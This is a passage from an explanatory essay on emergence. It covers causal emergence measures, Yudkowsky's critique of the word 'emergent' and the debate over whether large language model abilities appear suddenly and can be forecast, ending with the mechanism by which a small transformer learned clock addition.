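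The revision makes other changes that are clearly improvements. Hoel now discards any grouping that fails to reproduce the system's behaviour over the next five steps. He also no longer looks for a single best level. In the old theory, a large-scale description with a higher score could replace the small-scale one entirely, which he came to find counterintuitive. He now credits each level with what it adds as the description becomes coarser.

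*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends this to every possible grouping of a system's states. A system with only eight states has 4,140 groupings, most of them useless. In one system with six states, the ungrouped description scores 0.63, a carelessly chosen grouping scores 0.13 and a good one scores 0.84. In another system, with five states, only 5 of the 52 descriptions score higher than all the more detailed descriptions beneath them. The one that contributes most divides the states as a person probably would, into the starting state, the two states the system cycles between and the two where it gets stuck.

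Used this way, the score is a tool for finding sensible descriptions, which may prove to be its main value. *Emergence* (2025), a review, reports that researchers applied the earlier measure to networks of interacting proteins from more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. This is a difference in how the networks are organised, but it doesn't show that biologists would predict the proteins' behaviour better from a description that leaves out individual proteins.

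### Information that no single part carries

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) define causal emergence differently in *Reconciling emergences*. For them, a property of the whole is causally emergent if it predicts something about the future that the parts, taken separately, do not.

Their examples use *parity*, which is whether a number is odd or even. Suppose there are three switches, each on or off at random. At the next moment all three change at random, except that there is a 90 per cent chance that the number of switches that are on keeps its parity. Someone who sees only one or two switches can predict nothing, because the switches they can't see could make the total either odd or even. Someone who sees all three has 0.53 bits of information about what comes next. Information theorists call this *synergy*, because the information is available only from the three switches together.

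Here the parity of the whole predicts its own future but not the future of any individual switch. Rosas and colleagues call this *causal decoupling*. In another example, the parity at one moment determines whether the first switch is on at the next, which they call *downward causation*. The term sounds like Sperry's, but the effect comes later than its cause, so this is the kind of downward causation that Kim found harmless.

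Unlike Hoel's, this approach doesn't require a complete table of how every state leads to every other, and researchers can apply it to recordings of a system they haven't manipulated. Rosas and colleagues try it on the Game of Life, electrical activity in the brain and a model of flocking birds. But "causal" here means only that one thing helps to predict another, and Hoel objects that this can miss causes. If each component in a ring copies its neighbour but the components always start in the same state, nothing varies, so there is nothing to predict and the measure is zero, even though each component still controls the next.

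Rosas and colleagues note that the result also depends on what we count as a part. We could describe the same three switches by listing the first switch, the second switch and whether the total is odd or even (its parity). We can work out the third switch from these, so no information is lost. But parity is now one of the parts, and its future can be predicted from it alone, so there is no longer any causal emergence. The measure isn't arbitrary, though, because there is often a good reason to treat switches or neurons as the parts.

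Of these measures, this one comes closest to the popular idea that the whole is more than its parts. It quantifies the difference between knowing the parts one at a time and knowing them together. But knowing them together is enough to work out the parity.

### Do the parts leave any facts open?

None of these researchers has found a fact about a whole that its parts don't determine, and most of them say so. Hoel writes that causal emergence can occur even when the large scale is fully reducible to the small one. Rosas and colleagues' definitions cover only properties that add nothing to a forecast once the complete state of the parts is known.

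Hoel answers Kim's exclusion argument by claiming that the gain in causal strength is irreducible even though the levels are reducible. But anyone can calculate the gain from the small-scale table of states and probabilities, as the eight-state example shows. The scores at every level stay the same unless the table changes.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook on emergence, argues that supervenience just means that the whole is a function of the parts, with exactly one state of the whole for each state of the parts, and he thinks this is all that reductionists need. Broad would have replied that such a function might exist even if no one could deduce it. In the models discussed here, however, the function is simple and explicit, such as counting the molecules in a chamber. Shalizi defines a set of large-scale variables as emergent if it is a function of the small-scale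 ones and people can predict it more efficiently than they can predict the small-scale ones.

Aaronson accepts that he scratched his nose because it itched, and that this explains more than a list of particles would. But he does not think this should trouble reductionists, who already believe that noses are made of particles and that noses itch.

Causal emergence also may not survive at the lowest level of physics. Walker (2016), in *More is Not Just Different, its Causal*, a commentary on the 2013 paper, is enthusiastic about the theory but points out that its examples involve irreversible steps, in which different states lead to the same result. The basic laws of motion are reversible. Hoel agrees that causal emergence vanishes if every state has one certain successor and no two states have the same successor, as in a sealed box of molecules that obeyed Newton's laws exactly. He replies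 that scientists almost never work with such a system, because their models leave things out and the outside world interferes. If so, causal emergence may be common in scientists' models and absent from a complete description of the same events.

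## Does calling something emergent explain it?

To calculate effective information, researchers have to write down a system's states and how each leads to the next. Most people who call something emergent do nothing similar. When asked how a brain produces intelligence, they may say that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon, which can sound like an explanation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, argued in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that this answer explains nothing.

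### Yudkowsky's argument

Emergent behaviour is usually defined as behaviour that arises from the interaction of many simpler parts. Yudkowsky pointed out that, taken literally, this covers everything larger than a quark. He thought that calling a market crash emergent tells people no more about it than saying "It's not a quark!", which explains nothing.

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that an explanation should change what we expect to see, but learning that intelligence is emergent doesn't let us predict anything new about how minds behave. Intelligence would be emergent whether thinking depended on the exact timing of nerve impulses or only on the number per second, so calling it emergent gives us no reason to expect one rather than the other. The label may even do harm, because people who feel they have an answer stop looking for one. He compared emergence to vitalism, the old doctrine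 that a special force animates living things, which also gave people a name for something they didn't understand.

He had no objection to the verb "emerge." We can say that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, provided that we follow this with a specific model we can judge, such as the quantum theory of how charged particles interact.

He suggested two tests for a sentence containing the word "emergent". One is to delete the word and see whether the sentence loses anything. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing", which seems just as informative. The other is to replace "emergent" with "magical" and ask whether the new sentence fits exactly the same observations.

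The deletion test is useful, but "emergent" fails it easily in his example because "product of neurons firing" already identifies where intelligence comes from. If "weakly emergent" is used in Bedau's sense, deleting it from "the R pentomino's final size is a weakly emergent result of Conway's rules" removes the claim that simulation is the only way to find that size. The test therefore distinguishes people who have a definite meaning in mind from those who don't.

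### Does anyone use the word this way?

Yudkowsky didn't name anyone who had made this mistake. In 2025, *Emergence Spirals*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, accused him of attacking a straw man when he compared emergence to magic. One reader responded by searching the web for "the power of emergence". The first page of results included an interview in which Steven Johnson, the author of a popular book on the subject, called emergence "something magical that happens in certain systems".

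Another reader objected that a search like this is bound to find bad examples. Yudkowsky quoted Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of his day, when he criticised vitalism, and critics of emergence should choose opponents of similar standing. The interview is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Johnson went on to describe ants that follow simple rules without knowing what the colony needs, which is at least the beginning of a mechanism.

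*Seq rerun the futility of emergence*, a later discussion of the essay, gives a better example. It reports that an academic book on how brains make decisions suggests that some psychological phenomena may be impossible in principle to reduce to lower-level science because they are "emergent". This is only a side remark in the book's introduction, but it uses the word in place of an argument. In the same discussion, someone recalls hearing a brain process described as emergent and replying that this was "correct, but unhelpful", since everything in the brain results from neurons firing.

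Some people who study complex systems share Yudkowsky's irritation. *A better way of thinking about emergence* (2023) opens with an invented quotation about emergence as the key to life. It says that both spiritualists and academics write such things, and calls this a disservice to the field. It points out that in a computer model of a flock of starlings, we can see everything from what each bird does to how the flock moves.

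### A label for a kind of explanation

Several of Yudkowsky's readers replied that the word is meant to classify things, not explain them. One wrote that it describes systems whose behaviour comes from the bottom up rather than from central control or deliberate design. On this reading, "life is emergent" means roughly that we don't need a designer to account for life.

Calling a traffic jam emergent in this sense rules out some causes. For example, police sometimes slow a motorway by driving side by side across all the lanes, and the queue behind them is not emergent. Ruling out such causes is useful, but it doesn't explain how the drivers affect one another. The definition is also narrower than the one most philosophers use. A wheel's rolling might not count as emergent because a wheelwright designed the wheel, even though none of its molecules roll.

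LessWrong member DragonGod offered a different defence in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, arguing that a property is emergent only if none of the components has it to any degree. So "consciousness is an emergent property of the brain" predicts that individual neurons are not conscious, and finding a slightly conscious neuron would refute it. By this definition, mass isn't emergent, because atoms have mass too, and a hive mind's consciousness isn't emergent if each of its members is conscious.

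DragonGod compared "emergent" to "recursive" in computing. Quicksort, a method for sorting a list, picks one item, puts smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other, and then sorts each side the same way, which makes it recursive. A programmer who knows only that quicksort is recursive couldn't write it, but she would have fewer possibilities to search through.

The comparison makes "emergent" seem more informative than it is. "Recursive" describes something about how a method works, whereas "emergent", as DragonGod defines it, only means that the parts lack the property. Calling thought emergent in this sense means that single neurons don't think, which most people already assumed.

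A commenter also objected that weighing more than a kilogram is as much an emergent property of the brain as being able to appreciate Mozart, since no neuron weighs a kilogram. We could exclude such dull cases by requiring the whole to differ "in kind" from its parts, but then we would have to explain what counts as a difference in kind.

One person proposed calling a property emergent if it makes no sense to ask whether the parts have it. A commenter objected that we can ask whether a neuron is conscious (presumably it isn't), so by this definition consciousness would not be emergent. Size might be, because it isn't clear what the size of an electron is. The person who proposed the definition then withdrew most of it.

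### Superconductors and ordinary wires

Another exchange tests this kind of definition. A reader asked Yudkowsky whether superconductivity and ferromagnetism, the kind of magnetism found in iron, were perfect examples of emergence. He answered that they were, but that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were too, and "That's the problem." A reader called Perplexed disagreed, arguing that a material that doesn't superconduct consists of parts that don't superconduct either, so nothing new has appeared.

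Perplexed was right if "non-superconductivity" means the absence of superconductivity. But someone else noticed that it could also mean ordinary conduction, with resistance, which is emergent too. On that reading, Yudkowsky had a good point. Lead conducts current with some resistance at room temperature and with none below about 7 degrees above absolute zero. Both kinds of conduction are emergent, so calling superconductivity emergent doesn't explain why the resistance disappears. Physicists could correctly have called it emergent throughout the decades when they had the necessary laws but couldn't explain it.

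Yudkowsky also told his critics that each of them was defending a different meaning of "emergent". In 2009 he was replying to the programmer Eric S. Raymond, who used the word to mean that intelligence couldn't be explained in terms of neurons and groups of neurons alone. This is a much stronger claim than DragonGod's. A neuroscientist could agree with DragonGod that single neurons aren't conscious and still hope to explain consciousness entirely in terms of neurons, which would be impossible if consciousness were emergent in Raymond's sense. Yudkowsky recommended that people stop using the word and say what they mean.

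People disagree about what "emergent" means, so a listener can't know which meaning a speaker intends until the speaker says. The word can still be useful, since scientists get by with "cause" and "intelligence", whose meanings are also disputed.

### Is "reducible" any better?

One reader argued that if calling intelligence emergent doesn't explain it, neither does calling it reducible to neurons. This is correct, and it follows from Yudkowsky's own standard, because he accepts only specific models as explanations. Saying only that the mind reduces to the brain doesn't help us predict what anyone will do.

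*The real difference between Reductionism and Emergentism* suggests that the two camps disagree about what an explanation is. In its example of a brick bridge, the reductionist needs only the bricks, their positions and a powerful computer to work out the forces on every brick and whether the bridge will stand. The emergentist says that this checks one design but doesn't help anybody design the next bridge, with a wider span, because builders need to know about arches to do that.

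The reductionist answers that his computer can generate thousands of random structures, find the ones that stand, look for patterns among them and turn those patterns into general principles. The emergentist replies that those principles are the features of the whole she was talking about. The essay concludes that it hardly matters who wins, as long as both sides recognise that finding general principles is much harder than solving a single case.

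Unlike either label, the principle behind the arch helps a builder design a bridge. The line along which the bricks pass on their load must stay inside the brickwork. This applies to bridges of any span and rules out some designs.

### *Emergence Spirals*

*Emergence Spirals*, whose author claims no expertise, agrees that people overuse the word "emergent" and tries to give it a stricter meaning. Under its definition, heat and noise from traffic are not emergent because they add disorder. An emergent system must become more complex than the sum of its parts and resemble other large-scale things more than it resembles its own components. For example, an eye is more like a camera than a big toe, even though eyes and toes are both made of cells.

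The post's best evidence is *convergence*, in which different components produce the same result. It says that eyes have evolved separately in more than 20 species, and that a slime mould searching for food can grow a network much like the Tokyo railway. It then describes an "emergent cycle" in which friction disturbs a stable system, the system settles into a new balance, and that balance supports something new, as roads support commerce.

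The reader who had searched the web objected that inventing a better concept and giving it the old name doesn't answer a criticism of the old concept. The author replied that critics should help refine an idea rather than throw it out. Both have a point, but the new definition doesn't make older uses of the word more informative.

Another reader asked what "complex" and "aligned" (the post's word for the resemblance) meant, and whether "complex" just meant "low entropy". The author's explanations didn't satisfy the reader. It is hard to tell, for example, whether a phantom traffic jam qualifies. It is one of the standard cases of emergence, but it serves no purpose and nothing obvious is built on top of it.

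The author also hoped that recognising a shared pattern would let people carry knowledge from one subject to another. For example, experience strengthens some connections between neurons, which resembles selection, so natural selection might suggest questions to ask about the brain. A commenter replied with an example from Yudkowsky's other writing. Companies compete, fail and sometimes produce spin-offs, but a spin-off inherits so little from its parent that improvements can't build up over many generations as they do in animals. We learn this by checking how inheritance works in companies, and couldn't have learned it from calling both processes emergent.

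### Which sense should trouble a reductionist?

Shalizi, who calls himself a reductionist, sorts the meanings of "emergent" by how much they challenge that view. In the weakest sense, an emergent property arises from the interaction of parts that don't have it. A gas's pressure and its number of molecules are both emergent in this sense. People can predict such properties well in advance, and no sensible reductionist denies that they exist.

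A second meaning adds that nobody could have predicted the property from the parts. Shalizi objects that we can never know this, only that we can't predict it ourselves at present. He also doesn't think prediction matters much if it means foresight, because scientists usually notice something first and work out a theory of the parts afterwards. Whether a property was emergent would then depend on the order in which people discovered things. Backward-moving traffic jams, for example, would count as emergent only because drivers met them long before physicists derived them from the optimal velocity model.

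In the third meaning, the property can't be deduced from, or explained by, the properties of the parts. If those properties exclude the relations between the parts, then pressure is emergent again, which doesn't threaten reductionism. If they include the relations and the deduction still fails, then reductionism is false as a universal claim, though it might hold for everything else and remain the best guide to research. This is the only sense that should trouble a reductionist, and it is close to Broad's definition. Shalizi doesn't see how anyone could establish a case of it, since we can only ever report that nobody has managed the deduction so far. He asks readers whether they know of any good candidates.

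Chalmers would offer him consciousness as an example. But the book on decision-making shows how easily people shift from one sense of "emergent" to another. Psychological phenomena are obviously emergent in the weakest sense. It doesn't follow that they are irreducible, which requires the third sense.

### A claim about jams that could be wrong

The ring experiments allow a more specific claim than "jams are emergent." On a single-lane ring, drivers who adjust their speed to the gap in front, with a short lag, will keep moving evenly below about 0.08 cars per metre and jam above about 0.09. If a wave forms, one car that stays close to the average speed will damp it.

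The specific claim names the components, the interaction rule, a threshold and an intervention. Here is how the two claims would fare on the 314-metre ring in Nagoya:

| Possible result | "Jams are emergent" | The specific claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cars flow evenly | Fits | Fits |
| 20 cars jam | Fits | Counts against it |
| 35 cars flow evenly | Fits | Counts against it |
| A car holding the average speed makes no difference to the waves | Fits | Counts against it |
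| One car alone on the ring is a traffic jam | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Only the last result would embarrass someone who had said no more than that jams are emergent, and nobody expects it.

The third result is roughly what happened with the cautious drivers on the first day in Nagoya. It counts against the specific claim as it stands and gives researchers a reason to measure how such drivers react. It doesn't count against the statement "jams are emergent", which gave no one a reason to measure anything.

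### A checklist for claims of emergence

Someone who calls a property emergent should be able to answer four questions:

1. **Which components?** "The brain" could mean neurons, regions or molecules, and a property may follow easily from one of these and not from another.
2. **Which interaction rule?** The answer should describe how a component responds to those around it, precisely enough for someone else to simulate or derive the result. It should also cover the arrangement and anything that enters from outside.
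3. **What does the claim forbid?** There should be some result, other than a component having the property by itself, that would show the claim to be wrong.
4. **Predictable from what, and by whom?** Anyone who calls a property unpredictable should say which facts the predictor has and how much computation.

"Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" answers only the first of the four questions. A claim about memory in a Hopfield network can answer all of them. The network's components are artificial neurons, and each one switches on or off depending on the sum of the signals from the others, weighted by the strength of the connections. A network of 1,000 neurons can store roughly 140 random patterns, and it stops recalling them reliably if many more are added. Physicists derived this limit from the switching rule and the connections, and anyone with a laptop can test it.

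## Can the capabilities of a large AI model be predicted from smaller ones?

Physicists derived the storage limit of a Hopfield network from its switching rule and connections. Nobody has done anything comparable for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models are networks with billions of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly their artificial neurons affect one another. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the network better at predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The finished model can also add, translate and write programs. No single parameter can do any of these things, so these abilities are emergent in the sense used so far, whether or not they appear suddenly.

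We could try to derive a large model's capability from its network's components, as we derived rolling from molecules, or test a series of smaller models and extend the trend. Almost all forecasts of AI capabilities are extrapolated from other models, which Kim would call inductive prediction. But a small model isn't part of a large one, just as a toy car's wheel isn't part of a lorry's wheel. So even if the extrapolation fails, the capability may still follow from the large network's own parts.

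Anyone who has a trained model's parameters can run it and see how it answers a question. But companies need forecasts before training, to decide whether to pay for it, and governments need them to prepare for dangerous abilities.

### Abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it but larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models. This makes emergence relative to a method of prediction, much as Hempel and Oppenheim recommended. Here the method is extrapolation rather than derivation from parts.

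One of their examples was a set of short arithmetic problems. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, increased by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar sharp rise, but only at 68 billion.

On another test, about the meaning of a word in context, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the network had the wrong design or training objective, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without a major change in design. So a lack of improvement as models grow is weak evidence that even larger models will also fail.

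Factors other than size also mattered. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while two larger models, GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion, did not. They suggest that PaLM may have had better training data. A threshold measured in parameters therefore applies to one way of building and training models, just as the density at which cars jammed in Nagoya applied to one way of driving.

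### A task with 50 steps

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the models. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, then

chance of success = p⁵⁰

At 90 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of success is about 0.5 per cent. At 99 per cent, it is about 60 per cent. Here is a series of imaginary models, each making half as many mistakes as the one before:

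| Mistakes per step | Steps right out of 50, on average | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 0.001% |
| 10% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 2.5% | 48.8 | 28% |
| 1.25% | 49.4 | 53% |

Someone who saw only the last column might think that the early models were learning nothing. A short test would make this mistake more likely, because a model with a 0.5 per cent chance of success on each task would score zero on 100 such tasks about 60 per cent of the time.

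Real scores sometimes fit this pattern. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, report results for three-digit addition of 1 per cent with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. If we assume that every answer has three digits and that each is equally likely to be right, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, which gives 22, 43 and 93 per cent. That is a gain of about 19 percentage points for each doubling in size between the first two models and 13 for each doubling after that, so the late jump has gone. (The calculation is rough, since many of the answers have four digits.)

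Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement with model size. When they kept the strict score but added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scores. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely.

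The researchers also deliberately created an apparent jump in ability. In a series of small networks, larger ones were steadily better at reconstructing pictures, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when they counted only pictures whose error was below a cutoff.

These experiments show that a sudden rise in a score need not reflect a sudden change in the model. Schaeffer and colleagues say their results don't rule out emergent abilities in large models. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, a research institute, that they had seen no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts". The experiments don't address that question, because they compared large models with small ones. No single parameter can add, even if the network's ability to add improves smoothly.

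A smooth trend can also be hard to use, because a small error in forecasting the accuracy of each step can become a large error over many steps. If a forecaster expects 98 per cent accuracy per step and the true figure turns out to be 99 per cent, she will predict a 36 per cent chance of finishing the 50-step task when the actual chance is about 60 per cent.

### Do any jumps survive a smoother score?

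For some purposes, the strict score matters most. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't reach the right person, and a program with one wrong character may not run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this point about practical and policy decisions in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. For someone who wants to know when a model will be able to complete a dangerous task, a score that gives partial credit is useful mainly as an early warning.

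Other replies are about the evidence. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. (A loss of 2.2 is equivalent to choosing between nine equally likely tokens.)

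Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions by the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. This score can rise gradually, yet it too began to improve only near the same loss. Another smooth measure, the Brier score, had started to improve earlier, but it also depends on how a model divides its probability among the wrong answers. Under the new score, the curve still showed a threshold, but it was more a bend than a leap because performance climbed gradually afterward. Even so, a forecaster who had seen only the flat part of the curve could not have predicted the rise from it.

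A task designed by a researcher can have an absolute threshold. *Transformers*, the type of network used in most language models, process text in a series of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring method wouldn't help a network with too few. This is a counterexample to the claim that all such thresholds are illusions, but it doesn't show how many everyday tasks have an absolute threshold.

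*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several smooth measures, including the variety of words in the output, jumped at the same time during training. This is harder to attribute to a single badly chosen score. A few genuine jumps would not show that the earlier examples were genuine, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook published this month, still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

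### Forecasts from loss and from fine-tuned models

Loss is easy to forecast. It falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, parameters and data, and they can extend that curve from small models to much larger ones. It is harder to predict how well a model with a given loss will perform a particular task.

In Du and colleagues' experiments, models of different sizes had similar test scores when they had the same loss, training data and design. But when Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), test scores closely followed a straight-line trend, after rescaling, in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend, so a trend that fits one laboratory's results may not predict another's.

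One response is to stop assuming that every task follows the same type of curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from the records of many models to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve. This is a clear improvement, but an average can hide the failures that matter most. Missing a jump of 60 percentage points on one of 66 tasks would add less than one point to the average error.

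Snell and colleagues tried the harder problem of predicting when models will start to beat chance, using only models that can't yet do so. They relied on *fine-tuning*, which is extra training on examples of one task. A model that fails when its prompt includes a few examples may succeed after fine-tuning on hundreds. The more examples the researchers used, the weaker the models that began to succeed. They described the loss at which this happened by

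starting loss = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are numbers fitted to the results. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The forecasts came within 0.1 of the true starting loss on all four tests. Some worked using models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed to beat chance. This is impressive for a method that starts with models that fail the task, but a factor of four is not very far ahead. The first GPT-3 model to manage four- and five-digit addition used about 13 times as much compute as the first to manage three-digit addition. Forecasters also have to choose the task in advance, so the method can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

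### When the same training gives different results

All these methods assume that a model's size, data and training determine its capability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that chance can matter a great deal. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each size, they trained hundreds of networks that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training examples.

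At many sizes, some networks had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and others hadn't, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size. Suppose it was 10 per cent at one size, then 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at the next four. A company that trained one network of each size might see three failures and then two successes, which would look like a sudden breakthrough at the fourth size. Another company using the same recipe might see the breakthrough at the second size.

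The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a smooth one, so scoring alone doesn't explain them. There was also a real minimum size of three layers. No network with fewer layers learned the method, but at three layers some suddenly did. The size at which most networks succeeded was larger, so someone with only one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

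Training hundreds of large models would cost far too much. Zhao and colleagues therefore made 80 copies of an existing model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset the last layers of each copy and continued training them. When a tenth of the new training data came from a multiple-choice exam, some copies scored almost zero because they never learned to give an answer in the required form. Others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. All copies of a model three times as large did about as well as guessing or better. The jump in scores therefore came largely from learning the format of the test. Resetting a few layers is only a substitute for training from the beginning, and the largest models may vary less.

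In the Nagoya experiment, traffic with 28 to 30 cars could either flow or jam at the same density. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that forecasts for AI models near a threshold should also allow for two outcomes, by giving the probability that the model will acquire the ability and a separate estimate of how well it will perform if it does.

### A steady index and a sudden score

Forecasters can also combine many models' scores on many tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a varied collection of models to estimate the best results achievable with a given amount of training compute. Estimating the best results, instead of predicting a single score, allows for the large differences between models with similar compute. These differences often come from *post-training*, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions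 or perform particular tasks.

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best model scored 125.8 in March 2023, 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Extending that trend from the August 2025 score gives about 166 for September 2026, nine months after the data ended and only one point below the actual score.

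Scores on a single test can follow quite a different pattern. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score at the test's release in March was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

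These results are compatible. A test gives little information when it is far too hard for every model or has become too easy. In between, scores may rise quickly. An index combining many tests of different difficulty can climb steadily as one test after another goes through this stage. We can't tell from the steady trend which test will be next, and someone who had only the 0.50 per cent from March would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from.

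Neither series isolates the effect of size, because the models came from different companies and differ in their training data, post-training and design. Developers also had six months to work on puzzles of this kind. Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that passes the puzzles to a model and controls what information stays available to it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. A forecast based only on the model would not have accounted for this difference of 37 percentage points.

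### Is a jump enough for emergence?

Krakauer and colleagues think that much of this debate uses the wrong idea of emergence. They argue that emergence in physics depends on whether a coarse-grained description still predicts what will happen, and that it doesn't have to be sudden. A program may start working only when somebody adds its last missing line, but the suddenness doesn't make the improvement emergent.

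They would call a language model's ability emergent only if success on a task comes with a new, simplified representation inside the network. Researchers would have to find a few internal variables that explain the behaviour and let them ignore most of the individual parameters. Test scores alone can't establish this, because a network might get the same answers from a huge collection of memorised examples and rules that only work in special cases.

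They also distinguish systems such as fluids, whose complicated behaviour comes from many simple parts, from brains and language models, which absorb much of their structure from a complicated environment. If training data already contains the solution to a problem, the network may have copied it instead of producing anything new. This warning is sensible, but it shouldn't exclude every trained ability from counting as emergent, because a network can learn a general method from examples that never state it.

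Their definition is stricter than the one used so far, under which addition is emergent simply because no single parameter can add. The stricter definition helps researchers know what to look for, but it is less useful to someone preparing for a dangerous capability, who will care about a jump whatever its cause.

One promising case that Krakauer and colleagues discuss is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network used the representation to choose legal moves. Researchers have found a much clearer mechanism in a network that adds numbers.

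### How a small transformer learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a single-layer transformer that had to do addition on a clock with 113 hours, in the same way that five hours after nine is two on an ordinary clock. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing.

The network soon answered nearly all its training sums correctly but did badly on those it had not seen. After about 10,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose quickly to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

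By examining the parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network added two numbers, a and b:

1. It represents each number as an angle. At one setting, for example, each unit is 14/113 of a full turn, so 113 units make exactly 14 turns and bring the angle back to where it started.
2. It combines the two angles using the rules cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives the angle for a + b.
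3. For each possible answer c, it calculates the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. The cosine is 1, its highest value, when c is correct.
4. It does this at five settings, with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns per 113 units, and adds the results together. The answer with the highest total wins.

On this clock, 100 + 20 is 7. At the 14-turn setting, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At the 35-turn setting, 15 is nearly half a turn away from 7 and scores −0.99. Using several settings makes the correct answer stand out.

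Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network's calculations. Removing any one of the five settings made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them, reducing the loss by 70 per cent. This is strong evidence that the network adds in this way. The account also derives a capability from a network's components, and the five settings are the kind of simplified internal description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

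The same account helped to explain the sudden improvement. For each stage of training, the researchers measured how well the network would have done using only the five settings, and how much worse it would have done without them.

| Epochs | What happened inside the network | Performance on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorised the training sums | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The method for adding developed gradually | Still poor |
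| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded | Improved suddenly |

The training procedure penalised large parameters, and the general method needed smaller ones than memorising did. Training therefore gradually strengthened the general method and later removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with that method. The ability developed for thousands of epochs before the test scores showed it, as a wave of braking can grow for some time before any car has to stop.

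This doesn't mean Nanda and colleagues could have forecast the improvement. They knew which five settings to track because they had already found them in the finished network. They also say they had no general way to predict when the sudden change would happen.

### How far have these derivations gone?

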